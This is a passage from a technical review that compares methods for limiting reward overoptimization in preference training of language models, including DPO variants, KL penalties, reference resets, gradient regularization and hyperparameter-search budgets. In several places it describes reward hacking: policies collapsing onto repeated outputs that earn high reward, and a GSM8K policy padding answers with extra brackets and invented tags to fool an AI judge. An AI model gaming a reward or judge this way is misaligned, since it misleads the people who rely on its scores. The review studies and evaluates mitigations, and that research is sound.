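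Their explanation is that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change a pairwise loss, such as the usual reward model loss, but does change a pointwise loss. The table shows how strongly each loss changes with each score when the policy already ranks a pair correctly, with a score of 3 for the preferred response and 2 for the other. A negative number means that training raises the score.

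| | Preferred response, score 3 | Rejected response, score 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss | −0.27 | +0.27 | 0 |
| Pointwise loss | −0.05 | +0.88 | +0.83 |

The pairwise loss widens the gap between the two responses' scores without changing their average. The pointwise loss mostly lowers scores for the prompt as a whole, although the ranking is already right. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this uses up some of the model's capacity. The model has capacity to spare on easy tasks, and neither kind of loss works well on very hard ones, so the difference should appear at intermediate difficulty.

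A toy experiment is consistent with this account. The researchers trained small networks to rank pairs of numbers and repeated each run with 1,000 random seeds. Without a built-in bias toward certain prompts, the two kinds of loss were equally accurate. With the bias, pairwise losses were clearly more accurate when the network had three hidden units, but the gap closed when it had more than four.

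The evidence from real models is weaker. The researchers classed the 3-billion-parameter chat runs as too hard and the 8-billion-parameter runs as intermediate after seeing where the gap appeared. They found the predicted difference in prompt bias with Llama 8B but mixed results with the smaller model. Even if the explanation is wrong, a developer choosing among these losses has good reason to prefer a pairwise one, such as DPO.

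### A ranking with equal budgets

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) covered more algorithms with a coarser search. They tested about 17 algorithms on Reddit summarization and on dialogues labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness, using more than 3,500 training runs and over 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. For each algorithm, they tried three values each for the learning rate, the weight of the KL term, and one setting specific to that algorithm. They chose the settings after talking to the methods' developers, which is a sensible way to keep unfamiliar methods from losing because they were misused.

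A second study with equal budgets found no newer loss that clearly beats DPO. The methods that consistently performed best were IPO, DPO, REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient algorithm, simpler than PPO), GRPO and best-of-n cloning, which trains the policy to imitate the best of several samples. The other direct preference losses in the study, such as KTO and EXO, were not consistently among the best. The study used online DPO, which collects new preferences during training, so its results may not apply to DPO on a fixed dataset.

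PPO is also missing from the list, but the study is a poor test of PPO because it did not tune the batch size. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, batch size made a large difference to PPO's results on code.

The evaluation could not separate methods of similar quality. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compared each policy with the SFT model on 200 prompts, and Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If people would prefer one policy 60% of the time and the judge's errors are random, the judge will prefer it 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the time. The standard error with 200 prompts is 3.5 points, so a fairly large advantage would be hard to distinguish from no advantage.

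The policy and the learned reward model had only 2 billion parameters each, and larger ones may behave differently. The learning rates tested were 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and DPO did best at the lowest on all three tasks. A rate below 10⁻⁷, or between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, might have worked better for it.

For overoptimization, the larger problem is how the researchers picked the winners. They first filtered the runs by reward combined with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. Because the policies were trained to raise reward, this filter can favor a run that exploited the reward model over one that stopped before doing so. Spangher and colleagues saw policies collapse onto repeated identical outputs while earning high rewards, and they warn readers to look at win rates as well.

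### DPO, IPO and SLiC past their peaks

The scores so far compare each loss at or near its best settings, where a run should not be badly overoptimized. They don't measure how quickly quality falls when β is too small or training runs too long. The 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues was designed to measure this for DPO, IPO and SLiC.

IPO is the oldest of the losses aimed at this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, where they questioned the assumption that a reward for each response can replace preferences between pairs. DPO takes this assumption from the Bradley-Terry model, in which a response that always wins must have an infinitely higher reward than the response it beats. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so every preferred response appears to win every time.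 DPO can then always lower its loss by widening the gap, whatever the value of β.

IPO instead maximizes the probability of winning a comparison, minus a KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the solution, which weights each response by exp(probability of winning / τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the weight stays finite even for a response that always wins. With h(y) again standing for the log ratio from the DPO loss, the resulting loss is

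( h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) − 1/(2β) )²

The gap now has a target, which is 5 when β = 0.1, so the policy should raise the odds of the preferred response by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and no further. At that gap, DPO with the same β still has an update weight of 0.38, not far below its initial 0.5.

The early evidence for IPO came from a synthetic bandit problem, a choice among a few fixed options. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO can overfit on this problem while IPO does not. Such a test can show that the overfitting occurs, but not how much it matters for a language model trained for only one epoch.

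Rafailov and colleagues compared IPO with DPO on Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on Reddit summaries. They tried seven values of β for each loss and scored four intermediate checkpoints and the final one. Because this varied DPO's β and stopping point, it is a fairer test of IPO than a comparison with one DPO run. They kept the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁷ throughout.

All three losses overoptimized as KL divergence grew, and the smallest model began to decline almost at once. DPO and SLiC behaved alike, while IPO was less prone to overoptimization, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. (The researchers also found the hump for DPO and SLiC with a Gemma model on a different dataset.)

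IPO also reached lower KL divergences at the same β, but that alone is not an advantage, because β enters the two losses differently and a larger β would lower DPO's KL divergence too. IPO's flatter decline is better evidence. It shows that IPO is safer when the best stopping point is unknown, but it doesn't show that IPO's best checkpoint beats DPO's. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods, IPO led by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 8B and trailed slightly with the 3B model and in mathematics.

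SLiC complicates the explanation of why IPO helps. Its loss is max(0, 1 − β[h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)]), which drops to zero once the gap h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) reaches 1/β, so SLiC, like IPO, stops widening the gap. If DPO's main problem were that it never stops widening the gap, SLiC should have held up better than DPO, but it did not. Unlike SLiC, IPO also penalizes a gap that exceeds its target, which may explain why its policy stays closer to the reference.

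Setting a target for the gap also doesn't fix the weakness that Xu and colleagues described in DPO, whose loss can be at its minimum even if the policy mostly produces text that appears nowhere in the data. Rafailov and colleagues tested all three losses for this in a small artificial problem where they could track the probability of every possible sequence. After training on a single preference, the policy moved a substantial share of its probability to sequences outside the training data, with every loss and at each of the three values of β they tried.

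A developer also can't find the stopping point from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward on preference pairs had much relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models had both better training statistics and higher win rates. A developer who wants to stop DPO at its peak therefore needs a judge or human raters, just as with PPO.

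### Chi-squared preference optimization

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that overoptimization happens at least partly because DPO uses preference data badly, since the KL divergence is the wrong measure of drift. If the only cause were that the data lacked the necessary information, no loss function could help.

A reward learned from the reference policy's responses is accurate, on average, for responses that the reference policy often gives. Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that its error on a new policy's responses grows with the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. Up to constants, this divergence is the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the new policy's responses, where π is the new policy and π₀ is the reference policy. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If the new policy makes a response 1,000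 times as likely, the ratio is 1,000 but its logarithm is only about 7, so the KL penalty does little to discourage the policy from relying on a response that the data barely cover.

Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm in DPO's loss. Let z(y) = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) and φ(z) = z + log z. The loss is

−log σ( β φ(z(y⁺)) − β φ(z(y⁻)) )

with the quantity inside σ clipped to a fixed range. Keeping the logarithm means that the method penalizes both divergences, which the derivation needs. The change limits how much the best policy can favor any response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, DPO's solution can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(1/β), and χPO's by only about 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1, these are 22,000 and 11.

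The paper shows the consequences with a small example in which a safe response is worth 0.5 and the reference policy gives it half the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of labelled pairs. One of them is worth 1. The other is worth 0, as are all remaining responses. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learned reward may then mix them up. The table gives the exact solutions in that case for n = 100. The loss is how much less true reward the policy earns than it would by always choosing the safe response.

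| β | DPO: probability of the worthless rare response | DPO: loss | χPO: probability of the worthless rare response | χPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.50 | 5.1% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.30 | 2.9% | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.08 | 1.7% | 0.11 |

At β = 0.05, DPO almost always gives the worthless response, while χPO rarely does. At β = 0.2, χPO does slightly worse than DPO because it stays too close to the reference policy. With the best β for each, DPO loses about 0.08 and χPO about 0.02, a gap of 0.06. At β = 0.05 the gap is 0.47, about eight times as large.

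However, tuning does not remove the whole difference. Huang, Zhan and colleagues give a more elaborate version of the example in which DPO does not come close to χPO even when each uses its best β. This answers, in theory, the objection that a new loss only beats a badly tuned baseline.

The theory assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, so it does not cover early stopping, which limits drift in practice whatever the penalty. χPO also still needs tuning, because the bound on its loss has one term that grows with β and another that shrinks with it. The β that best balances them depends on quantities nobody knows in advance, and according to the paper, it is unclear how to choose it from data.

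Another reason to expect smaller differences in real language models is that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. When a response is less likely than under the reference policy, z is below 1 and the extra term in φ adds less than β to its implied reward, so the two losses are nearly the same for such pairs. They differ mainly for responses whose probability has risen a lot. The paper compares χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries but calls these experiments preliminary, so the case for χPO still rests mostly on the theory.

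### Adding a supervised loss

A simpler remedy is to keep DPO's loss and add a supervised one. Liu and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2024, as did two other groups. The combined loss is

−log σ( β h(y⁺) − β h(y⁻) ) − αβ log π(y|x)

where α sets the strength of the added term and y is a response that the reference policy might give. The second term makes familiar responses more likely, so the policy has less probability to move to text outside the data.

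Averaged over the reference policy's responses, the supervised term −log π(y|x) equals the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the trained one, plus a constant. The term is therefore another penalty on drift, and α is another setting to tune. The penalty is largest when the trained policy assigns very low probability to responses that are common under the reference policy. A fair test would have to search β for plain DPO as widely as it searches α and β together for the combined loss. Otherwise, part of the gain might only reflect too little regularization in the plain DPO run.

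The existing guarantees for this method assume that the set of possible policies is convex, which does not hold for large language models. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail without convexity. Both the combined loss and DPO fail on their more elaborate example. This rules out a general guarantee, but the supervised term may still help on real data.

Two experimental results suggest using the supervised loss sparingly. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first rose as the preferred responses became less likely under the policy, and fell only later. Some loss of probability seems to be part of learning, and a large weight α on the supervised loss would prevent it, just as a large β does. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that keeping the supervised loss when training from an SFT model lowered ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.1% to 13.4%, and ASFT's from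 16.4% to 11.4%. Those runs gave the supervised loss full weight and didn't use DPO, so a small α might still help DPO.

POWER, from Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), combines a supervised term with a different regularizer. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for weighted entropy, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses and lets some responses count more than others. If w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights of the preferred and rejected responses, repeating the DPO derivation gives the loss

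−log σ( β[ w⁺ log π(y⁺|x) − w⁻ log π(y⁻|x) + w⁺ − w⁻ ] ) − ηβ w⁺ log π(y⁺|x)

where η sets the strength of the supervised term. If each weight is one divided by the response's length, the first part is almost SimPO, with a margin that depends on the two lengths instead of a fixed one. A gain over DPO could then come from length normalization, from the supervised term or from both. Tuned DPO is not a sufficient baseline for a loss like this. It should also have to beat tuned SimPO, with and without a supervised term.

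## Which alternatives have beaten a tuned KL penalty?

POWER replaces the KL penalty inside a DPO-style loss. Researchers have also tried to replace or change the penalty in reinforcement learning, and a few tuned its coefficient β before comparing. To beat a tuned penalty, a method should reach higher true quality at the same KL divergence, or a higher peak than the penalty reaches at its best β, and a method that only slows the policy down does neither.

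### Reference resets

An ordinary KL penalty measures drift from the SFT model for the whole run. Reference resets replace the SFT model, at regular intervals, with a copy of the current policy. Each reset returns the penalty to zero, so the policy can move further before the penalty builds up again. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long reasoning runs, introduced resets to keep the penalty from outweighing the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann et al.) tested them with a learned reward model.

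In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. If each round of training reaches the ideal solution for its penalized objective, the policy after k rounds is

π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( k r(x, y)/β )

which is also the ideal solution of a single run with coefficient β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore end where one run at β = 0.06 does, and a developer could get the same policy by tuning β.

The experiments gave different results. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using Dr.GRPO for reinforcement learning. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label the training pairs and to judge the final summaries against reference summaries.

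| Win rate | SFT model | DPO | DPO with resets (TR-DPO) | Dr.GRPO, fixed reference policy | Dr.GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The search over β was about equally large with and without resets. For Pythia 1B, it covered six values with a fixed reference policy and five with resets, and for Pythia 2.8B it covered four of each. The paper lists no values for the Qwen models on this task. Resets raised Dr.GRPO's win rate by 8 to 16 points in three cases and made no real difference in the fourth. In a plot of gold score against KL divergence for Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets.

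Ackermann and colleagues got 62.2% with only a KL penalty toward a fixed reference, after searching for β between 0.03 and 0.08. On a similar task with Pythia 1B, the SignCert-PO team got 21.0% from Dr.GRPO and 60.0% from its own method, but none of its six values of β fell between 0.01 and 0.1. That search may well have missed the best region for β, though the scores aren't directly comparable because the two teams' reward models and data may differ.

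Ackermann and colleagues also tested whether resets merely amount to a weaker KL penalty. They compared training with resets at β = 0.3 against training without resets at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps, when the two policies should in theory be roughly equal, the proxy rewards were similar but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. In another control, they kept the original reference policy and lowered β to β/i in round i, which has the same ideal solution as resets at every stage. This schedule clearly improved on a fixed β but did not match resets.

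So relaxing the penalty during training can produce part of the gain. Even a well-tuned constant β is not the strongest form of the KL penalty, so a method that beats it might still do worse than a good schedule. Ackermann and colleagues tried only this one schedule, on Pythia 1B, and a tuned schedule might come closer to the gain from resets.

Resets need many more training steps, and other evidence for them is mixed. Adding resets to DPO changed its win rate by less than 2 points in either direction. Xu and colleagues tried a gradual version of resets by adding a moving-average reference policy to PPO, and their dialogue score rose only from 0.716 to 0.718. No other group seems to have repeated the comparison between resets and a searched β with a learned reward model.

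### How gradient regularization works

Ackermann and colleagues think resets work by leading training to flatter optima, where a small change in the policy's weights barely changes the reward. In each round with Pythia 1B, the gradient first grew and then shrank. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses.

Gradient regularization seeks flat optima directly. It drops the KL penalty and maximizes

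J(φ) − (γ/2) ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where φ stands for the policy's weights, J is the expected proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient and γ sets the strength of the regularization. At the exact top of a peak, the gradient is zero whether the peak is sharp or flat. But noisy training never sits exactly at the top, and near a sharp peak even a small displacement produces a large gradient. The extra term therefore favors flat peaks.

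Computing the gradient of this term exactly would require second derivatives, so each update estimates it with a finite difference.

1. Sample responses, score them with the reward model and compute the gradient g₁ of the loss, which is −J.
2. Move the weights a tiny distance along g₁, to φ + εg₁, where the reward is slightly lower. Compute the gradient g₂ there, reusing the same responses.
3. Return to the original weights and update them with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

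If the reward surface is flat, g₂ is almost the same as g₁ and the correction is small. Computing the second gradient raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one set of runs, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the method added little to the total time.

If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, a reward model that gives two similar responses very different scores must be wrong about them. At a flat optimum the policy rarely produces such pairs, so it encounters fewer of these errors, which would make the reward model more accurate there.

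The proof assumes a policy with continuous outputs and Gaussian noise, but a language model picks discrete tokens. The proof also doesn't cover errors that change smoothly. For example, a reward model that steadily overrates longer answers might have a flat optimum in the wrong place. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularization could even cause reward hacking if such optima exist, though they did not see this happen.

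The mechanism has some direct support. When Qwen2.5 0.5B was trained on summarization with strong gradient regularization, the reward model's loss on the policy's responses fell below its starting level. This never happened in the runs with a KL penalty or resets.

### Gradient regularization against a searched β

The main test with learned reward models used AlpacaFarm. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the preference pairs and later judged the policies against reference responses. Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early based on its win rate during training, so they did not measure how the baselines performed long after their peaks.

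| Win rate | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The search covered more settings for the KL penalty than for gradient regularization. The listed grids contain five values of β and three of γ for the two smaller models, and two of β and one of γ for the 3B model. A later experiment reports a best γ of 0.03 for the 1.5B model, which is not in the listed grid, so the search over γ was probably a little larger than listed. The search also covered three learning rates for each method on the 1.5B model, and gradient regularization did best at a higher rate than the others, which a shared learning rate would have hidden.

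Gradient regularization's lead therefore can't come from extra tries, but it was only 1.6 points with each of the smaller models. It was 6.4 points with the 3B model, where the KL baseline had the least tuning, so a finer search over β might narrow that gap.

For the 1.5B model, the whole pipeline was run three times, with a new SFT model and reward model each time, and the table shows the middle result. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty every time, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. Resets did worse than the penalty in two runs, better in one, and about equally well on average, so their large gains on summarization did not carry over. The KL penalty's own win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across the three runs, a much bigger difference than any between the methods.

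Gradient regularization looks weaker on summarization. Ackermann and colleagues left it out of their main summarization comparison but tested it with Pythia 1B in an appendix experiment on design choices. At the best of four values of γ, it scored 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for a tuned KL penalty and 78.1% for resets. The appendix experiment used one seed, and its runs may differ in other ways from the main ones. In the same experiment, drawing new responses at the shifted weights lowered the best score to 53.0%, and shifting all the weights instead of only the transformer blocks lowered it to 53.6%.

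The biggest reported gains are on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The reward came either from a program that checked the policy's answers or from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge that was given the correct answer. Both setups also rewarded formatting.

| Accuracy | Checked answers, 0.5B | Checked answers, 1.5B | AI judge, 0.5B | AI judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
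| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented tags. Gradient regularization prevented this and scored 12 to 17 points higher than the KL penalty. But Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the KL penalty and reused β = 0.05 from their earlier experiments. With checked answers, the smaller model scored 8 points lower with this penalty than with none, so the penalty was probably too heavy there. They did not tune γ either, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and mention no such search for the KL penalty.

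Explicit gradient regularization has beaten a tuned KL penalty on one dataset, but only by a small margin except with the largest model. Its developers don't plot quality against KL divergence, so it is unclear whether the method gives higher quality at the same KL divergence. There seems to be no independent replication.

### Penalizing where a policy ends up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that the usual penalty measures the wrong kind of drift. It compares the actions two policies take in the same situation, but small differences in action at each step can lead to very different situations. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, for example, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step let blood glucose move far outside the healthy range.

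Their method penalizes differences in the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of situations and actions that a policy encounters over time. (They call it ORPO, but it has nothing to do with the preference loss of that name.) They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation r > 0 on the reference policy's behavior, and prove that

G_true/σ_true ≥ (1/r) [ G_proxy/σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ]

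Here G is a policy's gain over the reference policy, σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. A better proxy needs a smaller penalty. The argument for using chi-squared rather than KL divergence is the same as for χPO.

Laidlaw and colleagues searched over coefficients for every type of penalty, with a wider range for KL than for chi-squared. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds at the best coefficient.

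| | Reference policy | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | Chi-squared, occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
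| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as for actions | not run |

In the simulators, occupancy regularization clearly beat a tuned KL penalty. On glucose control, no KL coefficient gave a higher median than the reference policy, while occupancy regularization achieved 86% of the gain available from training on the true reward. Almost all of the advantage comes from penalizing occupancy, since switching the action penalty from KL to chi-squared barely changed the results.

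The penalty on occupancy, which is the part that works, can't improve ordinary RLHF. The model gives one response to each prompt and meets no later situations, so a penalty on occupancy is mathematically the same as one on actions. That leaves only the switch to chi-squared, which gained 0.13 on the language model, less than half the standard deviation of the KL result across seeds (0.27). Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that occupancy might matter for models that use tools or hold long conversations, but they did not test any.

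*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds a new method on the same correlation assumption. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether a suitable coefficient exists. It compares three policies in each of four gridworlds: a safe starting policy, a policy that exploits the proxy, and a good policy trained on the true reward. In many cases, no coefficient λ would make the penalized objective rank the good policy first.

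To see why, suppose the safe policy earns a proxy reward of 10 at a divergence of 0, the good policy earns 14 at a divergence of 2, and the exploiting policy earns 30 at a divergence of 4. The good policy beats the safe one only if the penalty weight λ is below 2, and beats the exploiting one only if λ is above 8, so no value of λ ranks it first. The same can happen with β in a KL penalty. However, the test ranked finished policies rather than training any with the penalty, and it comes from a paper that proposes a rival method.

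### Robust regret

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet change the reward instead of penalizing drift. Standard robust optimization assumes the reward model's scores could be wrong by some total amount δ, and picks the policy with the best worst-case reward. Wang and colleagues pick the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy under the same errors.

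Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with proxy scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and δ = 1. The policy that maximizes worst-case reward gives the top two responses a probability of 50% each, as if their proxy scores were equal, while the policy that minimizes worst-case regret gives them 60% and 40%. If the proxy ranks the responses correctly, minimizing worst-case regret always does at least as well as maximizing worst-case reward. In training, this hedging takes the form of the bonus for high-scoring but unlikely responses, and the bonus grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

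The regret method's gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and only 0.79 for standard robust optimization. Its peak came at a KL divergence of about 32. Neither GRPO nor PPO scored as high at any KL divergence, so the regret method also raised the reward-KL frontier at that point.

But none of these runs had a KL penalty, so Wang and colleagues never compared their method with one, tuned or not. If Gao and colleagues are right that the penalty only moves a policy along the same curve, the omission matters little for a comparison of peaks. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiments, however, leaving out the penalty reduced PPO's best gain by 8%. If GRPO lost the same share here, a tuned penalty would raise its gain from 1.27 to about 1.38, and the new method would lead by 4% instead of 13%.

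Wang and colleagues also describe a search over at least 35 settings for their own method, but no search for PPO or GRPO. The search mattered, because a version of their method that gives the whole bonus to a single sampled response peaked at 1.17, below both baselines. They ran the chosen setting with five seeds, so its lead is probably not luck, but a similar search might have improved PPO or GRPO.

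The advantage also depends on the reward model. In the main experiment, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. With a larger proxy that agreed on 95.2%, the methods' gold scores were much closer together. As with gradient regularization, all results come from the method's developers.

### Retraining the reward model on fresh samples

If a better reward model makes the choice of method less important, developers could improve the reward model instead. One way is to relabel and retrain repeatedly, as Wolf and colleagues did. Their study evaluates a widely used approach that they did not invent. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and labels for 1,000 instructions per round.

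Overoptimization shrank over the four rounds, and the gold score at a given KL divergence rose. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Every round used the same very light KL penalty, so this isn't a comparison with a tuned penalty either. But Wolf and colleagues scored the policies throughout training, so a better choice of when to stop can't explain the higher curves.

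More data explains some of the improvement. The best approach trained each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far, which gave the fourth model four times as much data as the first. But the policy also improved when each reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions, so fresh labels help even when the amount of training data stays the same. Quadrupling the number of comparisons would raise the attainable gain by only about 10%, according to the formula from Aouad and colleagues. Wolf and colleagues did not try a more direct control, which would be to collect all 4,000 labels on the SFT model's responses and then tune β.

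The policy's starting point also mattered, and restarting from the SFT model in each round was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Continuing resembles reference resets, which worked well on summarization, but Ackermann and colleagues used a much heavier penalty with resets (β between 0.2 and 0.4), although the rewards may be on different scales. Resets probably need a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization within each round, because otherwise the next round starts from a policy that is already exploiting the reward model.

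## What is easier tuning worth when the best results are equal?

At their best settings, several mitigations do no better than a tuned baseline, but some of them are easier to tune. For example, Preference As Reward gives a developer a wider window in which to stop training, and ensembles with a variance penalty are not very sensitive to the penalty's weight. A developer who can do only a few runs may care more about this than about the highest score anyone has reached. Measuring this benefit requires knowing how results vary across many settings, which few studies of preference training report.

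### DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO over full grids

Ahrabian and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with three losses, using preference pairs about safety and helpfulness. To imitate the use of a released model, they tested the models on prompts from a different dataset with the same aims. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project supplied the gold score. They combined each loss's own settings with four learning rates and two training lengths, which gave full grids of 40 combinations for DPO, 48 for length-normalized DPO and 192 for SimPO. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 300 per combination.

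The best models' gold scores were within 0.05 points of one another, on a scale where DPO scored 1.6.

| Best model of each method | DPO | Length-normalized DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over the SFT model | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Win rate over the dataset's preferred responses | 77.1% | 77.7% | 79.5% |
| Average response length, in tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |

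In a direct comparison, SimPO's best model beat DPO's on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. SimPO had almost five times as many hyperparameter combinations to choose from, so this is hardly evidence that it can reach better results than DPO. Both length-normalized losses differed more clearly in producing shorter responses and staying closer to the SFT model.

Ahrabian and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the model at the 75th percentile of each method's settings, about the 10th best of 40 for DPO and the 48th best of 192 for SimPO. DPO's win rate against SimPO fell from 47.5% to 44.3%. They say that DPO declined sharply and the other two losses did not. "Sharply" seems a bit strong for this measure, since SimPO's win rate would have risen only from 51% to about 54% if ties were as rare as before. But the two length-normalized losses also had higher average scores over the whole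 grid, and many DPO runs never improved on the SFT model.

Among the top 10% of settings, DPO had the lower KL divergence. Ahrabian and colleagues attribute this to the failed runs, which had learned little. The advantage in length was also smaller outside the best settings. Among the top quarter of settings, length-normalized DPO produced more very long responses than ordinary DPO, while SimPO's responses were still the shortest.

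### The expected best score under a budget

The expected best score after k random trials is the average result of a search that draws k settings at random and keeps the best. A team that has already run B settings can estimate it without any more training. If the scores from lowest to highest are s₁ to s_B, the estimate that Dodge and colleagues give is

Σ sᵢ · [ (i/B)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/B)ᵏ ]

where the bracket is the probability that sᵢ is the best of k draws. (Other estimators exist. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares three and finds that the unbiased one has the highest variance.)

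Suppose two methods each have some settings that give a win rate of 60%, and all their other settings give 52%. The 60% settings make up 1 in 20 of method A's settings and 1 in 4 of method B's. The chance that k independent trials include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95ᵏ for A and 1 − 0.75ᵏ for B.

| Random trials | A: chance of a good setting | A: expected best | B: chance of a good setting | B: expected best |
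|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 52.4% | 25% | 54.0% |
| 5 | 23% | 53.8% | 76% | 58.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 55.2% | 94% | 59.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 57.1% | over 99% | 60.0% |
| 60 | 95% | 59.6% | over 99% | 60.0% |

A paper based on 60 settings of each method would probably report a tie, but someone who can do only five runs should expect B to score about 4 points higher, which is more than many published gains.

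The compute B saves depends on how likely the search must be to find a good setting. A 90% chance takes about 45 trials with A and 8 with B. At 300 GPU-hours per run, the searches take 13,500 and 2,400 GPU-hours, so B saves about 11,000. The saving also depends on how much compute each run uses. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) recommends multiplying the number of trials by the average compute per trial. If a run of B used five times as much compute as a run of A, B's search would take 12,000 GPU-hours and nearly all of the saving would disappear.

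A developer can also decide during the search when to stop. Navon and Bronstein (2022), in *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning*, estimate how much one more random trial should improve the best result. In the example above, a sixth trial adds 0.3 points on average for A and 0.5 for B, and an eleventh adds 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B. B's search soon isn't worth continuing because it has probably already succeeded.

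Estimates of these curves are noisy. Lourie and colleagues compared two text classifiers using 25 random trials of each. A different sample of 25 led them to a different conclusion about whether one classifier ever overtook the other. They propose confidence bands that cover the whole curve, so readers can see when there were too few trials to support a conclusion.

### How the grid affects the comparison

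The example assumed that 1 in 20 settings of method A were good. In a real study, this fraction depends on which settings the researchers include. Adding absurd values makes any method look fragile, and searching only near a known optimum makes it look robust.

This matters for the DPO results. SimPO was tried with 24 combinations of its own settings and DPO with five, but DPO's grid covered a wider range of β. DPO's highest β was 50 times its lowest, while SimPO's highest was 2.5 times its lowest.

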